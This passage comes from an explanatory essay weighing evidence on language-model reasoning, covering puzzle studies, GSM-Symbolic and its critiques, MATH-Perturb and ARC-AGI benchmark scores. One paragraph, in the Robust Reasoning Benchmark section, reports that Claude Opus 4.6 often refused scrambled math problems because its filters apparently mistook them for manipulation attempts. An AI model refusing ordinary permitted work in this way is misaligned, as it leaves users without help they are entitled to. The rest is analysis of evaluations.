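Voting helps only if the model does not keep making the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong in both of two independent runs. On the full problem, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. The system therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Accuracy fell to about 90 percent once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

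When the model started fresh for each move, its error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks increased. This suggests that accuracy falls in long answers because of the accumulating text, which fits Claude's trouble with tall towers.

The million moves depended mostly on the system around the model. People chose the strategy, split the task into steps and designed the voting, and software carried the position from one call to the next. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution and not the ability to find a strategy, but that models most often proposed this same strategy when nobody gave them one. The result doesn't overturn Apple's, because GPT-4.1 mini did not pass Apple's test, which required the full list of moves in one answer. It does show that a system can be reliable even when the model's single answers are not, at least when someone can divide the task into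 small steps in advance.

### Puzzle studies from 2026

Three studies published in March and April 2026 tested newer models on similar puzzles. None included a model released after February 2026, so their results don't establish how models from the second half of the year would perform.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found a weakness in the voting method. The study tested three reasoning models from April to August 2025 (o4-mini, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking) and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Every prompt included the solution strategy. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. On Checker Jumping, most steps almost never went wrong, but o4-mini failed a few steps more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each color, and GPT-5.2 did the same with 15.

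The chance of success is then the product of a different p for each step, so one step with a low p can make the whole product low. Voting makes that step even less likely to succeed. By the formula above, a model with a 40 percent chance of getting a step right has only a 23 percent chance once the winning answer needs a three-vote lead.

On this puzzle, some apparent planning failures in newer models are copying errors. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker when it rewrote a long row of identical letters, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test this.

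The remedy was to have the model look ahead when its answers disagreed. The system prompted it to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and pooled the predictions. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each color (323 moves) in 80 percent of runs. Apple's models had collapsed at about four of each color (24 moves), but they ran without such a system. GPT-5.2 also used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, or roughly 135,000 per move.

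The April study is closer to Apple's original design and reaches a similarly skeptical conclusion. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. The oldest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 14 months old by then, and Apple had tested it too. The others were Qwen Plus 0728, GPT-5 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all from the second half of 2025.

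Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly. This test can't distinguish the two on the Tower of Hanoi. They give the chance of success as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each move right and L is the number of moves. That chance drops abruptly as disks are added, even for someone who understands the algorithm perfectly but slips once in 100 moves. They also kept token budgets fixed as difficulty rose and counted unfinished answers as collapses, so some collapses may only reflect running out of tokens.

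GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 percent, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro also passed all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition holds. Most of the other models began failing at level three. But no model did well on every type of puzzle. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest Sudoku puzzles, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level four of the Tower of Hanoi.

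*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) gives better evidence that newer models still struggled with logic puzzles. Waugh took 300 puzzles of 20 kinds from a Japanese puzzle community whose members rarely publish solutions, which reduces the risk that models had seen the answers in training. The 51 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last two only weeks old. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3 percent in a single response without reasoning and 27 percent at its highest reasoning effort. At that setting, 35 percent of requests ended without an answer, mostly after two to three hours, and Waugh counted them as unsolved. GPT-5.2 answered the remaining 38 percent or so incorrectly.

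The number of moves accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. How far a compression program could shrink the list of moves accounted for about 39 percent. Repetitive solutions were easier than ones that needed a new decision at each step. So p^L is a poor guide across different kinds of puzzle, because p varies too much between them.

Waugh also let models make moves one at a time, check the board for broken rules and start over, which removes the assumption that every mistake is fatal. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 tried both ways at its highest effort, its success rate rose from 20 to 56 percent. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning rose only from 29 to 33 percent. These figures come from single runs on small sets of puzzles, and Waugh had no human scores to compare them with.

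## Reworded and altered mathematics problems

A long puzzle tests whether a model can complete many steps without an error. Skeptics who think models match patterns also use a quicker test, the perturbation study, which needs only short problems that a model can already solve.

Researchers turn a problem into a template by replacing its names and numbers with blanks. They give each blank a range of values and add conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. A program then fills in the blanks to make as many variants as they want. A model that has memorized the published problem, or one very like it, should do worse on the variants.

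Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known study of this kind, give an example about a boy picking fruit. In simplified form, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The problem can change in at least five ways:

| What changes | Altered problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Amara picks plums | 190 |
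| Numbers | 37 on Friday and 65 on Saturday | 37 + 65 + 74 = 176 |
| Length | On Monday he picks ten fewer than on Saturday | 190 + 48 = 238 |
| An irrelevant remark | Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small | 190 |
| Method | On Sunday he picks half of his three-day total | 204 |

In the last version, the 102 kiwis from Friday and Saturday are the other half of the total, so the total is 204. Doubling 44 out of habit gives the wrong answer.

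These changes test different things. New names should make no difference to someone who understands the problem. New numbers keep the same solution steps but can make the arithmetic harder. An extra clause gives the solver more to do, and a change that requires a new method creates a different and often harder problem, so even a good reasoner may score lower on these last two types.

### GSM-Symbolic

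Mirzadeh and his colleagues, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that need only the four basic operations. They made templates from 100 of the test problems and generated 50 variants of each, 5,000 in all. They tested 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every prompt included eight worked examples.

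The variants formed 50 sets of 100 problems, so each model got 50 scores. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. By the researchers' count, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. When only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. They fell more when the numbers changed, and most when both did.

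| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2b | 11.0% | 8.2% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drop of up to 65 percent reported in the Apple paper's abstract is Phi-3-mini's result, and it applies only to problems with irrelevant remarks added. New names and numbers lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.1 points, while o1-mini's rose from 93.0 to 94.5 percent. The 65 percent figure has spread despite these limits. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a June 2026 survey, attributes drops of more than 60 percent to added clauses or changed values, but in Apple's results changed values never caused a drop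 close to that size.

The largest drop that Apple reports for new names and numbers is Gemma-7b's, from 50.0 to 25.6 percent, and it is probably a mistake. Gemma-7b has exactly the same score and standard deviation on the variants as Gemma-7b-it, a version trained further to follow instructions, which scored only 33.0 percent on the original problems. Four other pairs of models also match, including Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version. It looks as if someone copied results from one row to another. Without Gemma-7b, the largest drop is about 12 points, for Phi-2.

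Extra clauses hurt the small models more. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1 percent to 64.8 percent with one added clause and 44.8 percent with two, while o1-preview's hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it significant that accuracy fell at an increasing rate while the number of reasoning steps grew steadily. Some of this is the same compounding of errors as in long puzzles, but a constant error rate doesn't quite fit. Phi-3.5-mini lost about a fifth of its correct answers with the first added clause and almost a third of the remainder with the second. But the clauses may not have been equally hard. In the paper's example, about a phone bill, the first added clause is another price cut, and the second is a discount that applies only if the bill is over $10.

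### How much of the drop was chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, objected that a spread of scores is just what anyone should expect from sets of 100 questions. Suppose a model has probability p of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its score on n questions then varies from set to set with a standard error of

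SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model whose true accuracy is 95 percent, the standard error on a test of 100 problems is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. Its score will therefore usually fall between about 91 and 99 percent, with no change in its ability.

GPT-4o's 50 scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, slightly less than the formula predicts. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with a predicted 4.1. The actual spread is smaller because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so chance affects its score less. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the highest and lowest of 50 scores are typically 13 or 14 points apart, so Gemma2-9B's 12-point gap is not unusual.

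Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper that chance is the wrong standard. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so changing the names should not change the score. They showed that Gemma2-9B sometimes failed on renamed versions of problems it had solved. They also conceded that their own results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

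Mirzadeh and colleagues have a point about names. Most of the models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain why a new name changed the answer. But they are asking for near-perfect reliability, which is different from the ability to reason, as it was with the Tower of Hanoi. People make mistakes too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues believe this is very rare on sums this easy.

Chance also affects the comparison with the originals, because each model's original score comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found a significant decline in three of the 25, a significant improvement in one, and no significant difference in the other 21. Two of the four significant results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, depend on the scores that appear to be copied.

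The other models may still have declined. A test on 100 questions will miss most drops of three or four points, and nearly all the differences were in the same direction. Ivanova and colleagues analyzed seven models from different families together and found some evidence of a general decline. If there were no real decline, a difference this large would occur about 5 percent of the time for the largest model in each family and 8 percent for the smallest.

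Ivanova and colleagues also found that at least one template made the sums harder. The original problem was about 62 toys in four groups of 31, 8, 9 and 14. Apple's template drew the total from 100 to 500 and the last group from 85 to 200, so it couldn't generate the original problem. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1 percent of the time with Apple's ranges, and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is about three quarters the size of the 5.9-point drop in the model's score on the whole test, although one template may not represent the other 99. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which is better at addition, the difference was only 0.8 points.

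Mirzadeh and colleagues replied by checking the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written answers. The model got 98.9 percent of them right on the original problems and 98.3 percent on the variants. If a problem takes three or four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points. Its score fell by eight, so arithmetic errors explain only part of the decline.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others and doesn't treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy on the variants. The numbers in Apple's variants were larger overall than those in the original problems, and after adjusting for their size, the drop was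 no longer statistically significant in four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, which helped them work out why each model did worse. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program and a computer did the calculations, so it had probably been making arithmetic errors. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the format made it list the known quantities first, which suggests it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the researchers left out the four from OpenAI.

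### Remarks that might matter

Apple's strongest evidence comes from adding irrelevant remarks to the problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues called this test GSM-NoOp because the remarks require no operation. Every model did worse, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every drop was statistically significant. When a problem included the remark that five of the kiwis picked on Sunday were smaller than average, o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190.

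In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at prices that the question says apply now, and a remark adds that they were 10 percent cheaper last year because of inflation. He owes $291. But o1-preview reduced every price by 10 percent and answered $261.90. It also didn't help much to put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the remark, although they showed exactly which calculation to do. (Some of the weaker models did improve a lot with these examples, which the researchers found notable but did not explain.)

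Word problems rarely mention things for no reason, so a pupil who reads that five kiwis were small may suspect that they should be left out. This objection is a poor defense of o1-preview's answer about the school supplies, since last year's prices don't affect what the buyer pays now. It is a better defense in some other cases. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items, which is wrong if the question means the purchase price, but the "if" does suggest that the donations matter to the answer.

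*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a re-test posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure how much this matters. Apple had never released GSM-NoOp, so the re-test used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new irrelevant remark for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then rejected every remark that it judged a reasonable person might take into account, which left only 117, or 12 percent. For example, it kept a remark about a bulk discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about fewer than 50, but rejected a remark that some of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three.

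With all the remarks, the drop was almost the same as in Apple's paper. With only the 117 approved remarks, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because the re-test used its version from August 2024, when Apple was doing its research, so its recovery can't be due to progress in AI. Something about the remarks must have made the difference, and ambiguity is a plausible explanation.

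The audit relied on a language model, GPT-5.5, to decide which remarks were irrelevant, so it may have kept the ones that language models are less likely to be misled by. A second AI auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the remarks and often disagreed with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 the month before. This remark closely resembles the inflation remark that misled o1-preview, and most people would ignore it when asked for today's price. The sample is also small. With 117 problems, the standard error at 95 percent accuracy is about two points, so the re-test can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of three.

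The re-test shows that models can ignore clearly irrelevant remarks, which contradicts Apple's broader suggestion that they convert statements into operations without understanding them. It will stay uncertain how much of the 2024 drop came from ambiguous remarks unless Apple releases the problems it used.

### Problems that need a different method

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem leaves the solution method intact, so a model could pass by memorizing the method and putting in new values. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested for this by making small edits that break the method. They took 279 problems from the highest difficulty level of MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote two versions of each problem, a simple one that can be solved in the same way as the original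 and a hard one that can't. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model that recites the original answer will be wrong.

The 18 models in the study had no tools, because a short program that tries every possibility can solve many of the problems. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
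| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple versions had little effect on the two reasoning models. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, showed the clearest sign of plain memorization. It solved 32 percent of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7 percent of their simple versions. It solved 5 percent of the originals from the test set.

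Every model did worse on the hard versions, but that alone proves little, because those problems are more difficult for anyone. Annotators often made them by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. A strong human contestant would probably score lower on them too, but the study has no human scores for comparison.

The wrong answers are the better evidence. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must each have been sitting next to the second. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of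 the ten people, and the two neighbors can go in either order, so 20 orders qualify and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified that the three had to be sitting together, but it treated the problem as the original one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude's to memorized methods. If the 20 are typical, o1-mini fell back on a memorized method in roughly 8 percent of all the hard problems. Claude could sometimes avoid this error. In 20 further attempts at the round-table problem, it got the right answer half the time, and only 30 percent of its mistakes were of this kind.

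Huang and colleagues also tried showing the models the original problem and its solution before the hard version, and the results support the same explanation. For the large commercial models, this corrected 24 to 40 percent of their earlier errors but introduced new errors equal in number to 18 to 40 percent of the earlier ones. Most models gained less than five points overall. The old solution contained useful mathematics, but it also led models to overlook what had changed.

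This is closer to what skeptics mean by pattern matching than the results for changed names and numbers are. But o1-mini still solved 78 percent of problems designed so that the familiar method fails, which a model that could only repeat familiar methods could not have done.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best models now do almost as well on school problems with new names, numbers and wording as on the originals. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, on 1,000 of Apple's variants and their originals. It solved 97.9 percent of the originals and 96.6 percent of the variants. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in five only the variant. That imbalance would be unlikely by chance if the 1,000 pairs were independent, but they come from only 100 templates, so a few troublesome templates could account for it. The drop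 was no smaller when Kutakh had the model write programs to do the calculations.

Rewording has also lost most of its effect on the strongest models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which rewords problems without changing the mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1 percent before the rewording and 96.4 percent after. Scores fell by about 3.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.4 for Qwen3-32B, and 6.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model.

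Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of AIME contest problems in 13 ways, such as reversing words, alternating the letters of two different problems, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model, which would be a defect in the product rather than a failure of mathematical reasoning.

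Some open models lost about half their accuracy. The output limit may explain part of that loss, because the models had to unscramble and solve each contest problem within 32,000 tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong. Models that did well may have unscrambled a problem and then remembered its answer, since the problems had been public for a year or more and kept their original answers. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models can handle scrambled text than that they can solve problems without memorized solutions.

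*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) used software instead of handmade templates to change the numbers in problems. The open models DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B also lost between 12 and 26 points on GSM8K problems, but they mostly stayed near or above 98 percent on two easier problem sets.

These losses are probably overstated. They are measured only on problems the model solved in their original form, so every random slip on a variant counts as a loss, while problems it first got wrong and then got right are left out. A model with an 83 percent chance of solving any problem, whatever its numbers, would appear to lose 17 points. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Gemma4 31B got 81 percent on the unaltered GSM8K problems, while the older and smaller Gemma2-27b-it got almost 90 percent in Apple's study.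 Something in the setup may have lowered the newer model's score even on the unaltered problems.

The newest leading models in these studies date from early 2026, and none of the later studies repeats the most demanding test, the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb*. The later studies show that changing a name or number in a problem seldom causes a leading model to get it wrong. Previously unseen problems, such as the proofs set at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, make it easier to judge whether such a model still uses a familiar method when a problem requires a different one.

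## ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles built to resist memorization

Chollet designed each ARC puzzle to have its own rule, so that practice on the others would help as little as possible, whereas an altered mathematics problem still resembles the original. A task usually shows two to five pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts at each new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colors. People see colored squares, while language models get rows of digits that stand for the colors.

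*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with colored rectangles and other shapes, all of which have holes. The rectangles are a color key. If the red rectangle has two holes, for example, every shape with two holes should turn red. The solver isn't told that there is a key, and working out a symbol's meaning on the spot had been a major challenge for leading AI systems. Another task combines several rules, requiring the solver to cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the colored shapes, and fit them into holes of the same shape.

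### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system more practice or by building the knowledge in. A fair test must therefore keep both to a minimum. ARC tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children typically acquire before age four. They require no language or facts about the world.

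For five years, no method scored well on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any method stayed around 34 percent. Reasoning models then scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7 percent for a preview of OpenAI's o3.

By then the test had known weaknesses. In the 2020 competition, most of the successful programs tried enormous numbers of combinations of simple operations. The best entry solved 20 percent of the hidden tasks, and all the entries combined solved 49 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) adds that most of the tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes blind search less likely to work by using tasks with several interacting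 rules or with steps that each depend on the one before.

### How people did, and which tasks stayed hidden

The ARC Prize Foundation paid 407 people to try candidate tasks in a conference room, and every task in the final evaluation sets had been solved by at least two of them. The foundation can therefore say that people solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2, but this is true by construction and isn't the score of a typical person. Participants solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, or 75 percent of attempts when the results are averaged by task. The Decoder gives 60 percent for the average test-taker. A pooled score can be far above any individual's, as with the 49 and 20 percent in the 2020 competition. (The individual figures may be a little low, because looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.)

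Anyone can study the public tasks. The foundation scores commercial models on 120 "semi-private" tasks, which have some risk of leaking because the models run on their developers' servers. It reserves another 120 fully private tasks for competition entries that run offline. The foundation matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, and it removed tasks that a single program could probably have solved together.

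### From 3 percent to 95

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, Data Phoenix reported scores of 0 percent for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, and an estimated 4 percent for o3. It did not expect o3 to exceed 20 percent even with far more computing power. Chollet and his co-authors generally treated scores under 5 percent as noise.

ARC Prize reports cost beside accuracy because it regards solving problems with few resources as part of intelligence (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). The December 2025 scores below for Claude Opus 4.5, Poetiq and the competition winner come from ARC Prize (2025). Scores from June 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives no costs. Kellogg reproduces the September 2025 figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists scores that ARC Prize verified for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and thezvi quotes the foundation's cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I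 Suppose*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% | – |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 | 16.0% | $2.17 |
| September 2025 | Pang's refinement system, using Grok 4 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| December 2025 | NVARC, competition winner (private tasks) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
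| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | 52.9% | – |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

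The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $150 per 90-minute session plus $5 for each task solved, or roughly $10 per task attempted. In December 2025, Poetiq's system cost three times as much per task as a person. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth as much as a person and solved more tasks than the average participant.

### What raised the scores

Longer reasoning was one cause. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on that year's competition, describes a task from the first version of the benchmark that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for longer reasoning, used 138,000 on the same task. The extra reasoning was unnecessary there, but on harder tasks it leaves room to notice and correct a mistake.

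A refinement system does something similar from outside the model. It prompts the model for a candidate rule, written as a Python program in Pang's system and in plain English in one by Jeremy Berman. It then tests the rule on the example pairs, whose correct outputs are known, returns the errors to the model, and prompts it for a better version, repeating until a rule fits every example.

The examples make this effective because they let the system check its own work before it answers. Suppose a model proposes the right rule only 5 percent of the time. If its proposals were independent, the chance of at least one correct rule in k tries would be

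P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 92 percent for 50 tries. The examples then eliminate most of the wrong rules, though a wrong rule can sometimes fit all of them by accident. Real systems also learn from their failed attempts. But if a model has no chance of thinking of the rule, more tries won't help, which is why refinement works better with a stronger model underneath.

Pang's system raised Grok 4's score from 16 to 26 percent for less than twice the cost. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent, but at about 38 times the cost. Poetiq later reported 75 percent with GPT-5.2 in its own tests, according to The Decoder.

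Refinement and longer reasoning can't explain all of the improvement in scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent at $0.96 per task without an outside refinement system, while its predecessor had scored 31 percent at $0.81. Cost is only a rough guide to how long a model reasons, but it rose by less than a fifth, so the newer model probably didn't reason for much longer, and most of its gain probably came from training.

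Training may have included puzzles like these. NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles and adjusted its network's weights on each new task's examples before answering. Commercial developers disclose much less about their training data. Since the public tasks and their solutions are online, a model could learn a good deal about ARC even if nobody deliberately trained it for the test.

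### Did the models learn the format?

Chollet and colleagues believe that developers' models now "overfit" both versions of the test, although they can't tell whether this is deliberate. They argue that a reasoning model can adapt what it knows to somewhat different tasks, so heavy training on the public tasks prepares it for the hidden ones if the two sets are similar enough. They aren't claiming that the models memorized the hidden answers.

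The ARC Prize Foundation cites as evidence a line of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta. Those are the correct ARC colors, but the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colors. The model had evidently been trained on ARC data and recognized it from the layout of the numbers.

That is good evidence of familiarity but weak evidence that familiarity produced the score. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help a solver see that holes are a color key. Knowing hundreds of published rules would help more, because a solver could first try the kinds of rule that ARC's designers tend to use. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how large this effect is. A perturbation study could measure it by giving models the same hidden tasks in an unfamiliar notation, with the digits reassigned or replaced by arbitrary symbols, and checking how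 much accuracy falls.

The public and hidden sets match closely, so a score on one can predict a score on the other. The match also makes the problem harder to avoid, because practice on the public tasks prepares a system for the hidden ones.

Very small systems give the objection some further support. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. A network that small is unlikely to have much general ability. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation tasks with a program that has no neural network and costs $0.000035 per task. GPT-5 scored lower on the semi-private tasks, though the two sets are not identical. Narrow methods can therefore solve part of ARC-AGI-2,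 so a modest score is weak evidence for or against general intelligence.

The hidden tasks, however, were new, and each has its own rule. A model that had learned only the format would still have to find that rule from a handful of examples, so the public tasks would give it at most a better set of guesses. Tasks could have leaked from the semi-private set, but the 2026 competition largely ruled out this explanation because its private tasks had never been on any company's servers. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on those tasks, with entries that anyone can run offline, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the top score, by Yi-Chia Chen.

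These entries were built for the competition, though, so their scores are much stronger evidence against leaked answers than against familiarity with this kind of puzzle. In July 2026 the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the grids but only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor, which also requires exploration. Skill at the grids evidently did not carry over to everything the foundation considers intelligence.

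### Which claim the early scores supported

The ARC-AGI-2 scores of spring 2025 were fair evidence that the models of the day were bad at combining several unfamiliar rules. They also seemed to support the broader claim that language models match patterns and can't cope with novelty, but they were poor evidence for Chollet's "near-total inability to adapt". At medium effort, o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1, whose hidden tasks were also new to it. ARC-AGI-2 was too hard for the model, and a score near zero can't show by how much.

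The skeptical claim about what the paradigm can do did not last. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8 percent, passing the average participant. In April, 13 months after the benchmark came out, GPT-5.5 reached 85 percent, the accuracy the foundation had set for its Grand Prize. It couldn't win the prize, which required an open-source system running offline. Even after a generous allowance for familiarity, these models worked out many new rules, each from a few examples.

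Skeptics who had attacked "pure scaling" were right about this test. Making base models bigger did little for ARC scores before 2024, and GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. Scores rose because of reasoning training and computation used while answering. But reasoning models belong to the current paradigm too, so the failure of pure scaling here doesn't count against the paradigm as a whole.

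Chollet's claim about efficiency is the hardest to settle. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy, while closing the efficiency gap still required fundamental science and new ideas. Measured in dollars per task, the gap closed within months, but that measure leaves out training. The human participants had a short tutorial before they started solving, while the models had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, probably including many ARC puzzles. If that experience counts, as it does in Chollet's definition, people may still be far more efficient learners than a model that scores 95 percent. The difference would matter most for skills with little training data, and solving ARC's public puzzles is no longer such a skill.

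## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. Each task is a small turn-based game that comes without rules, instructions or a stated goal. Unlike in the grid puzzles, which show every clue at the start, the player must discover what the controls do, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The test also measures efficiency by counting the moves a player needs to learn and beat an unfamiliar game. Efficiency was the part of Chollet's definition that the grid puzzles had left hardest to settle.

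### How the games work

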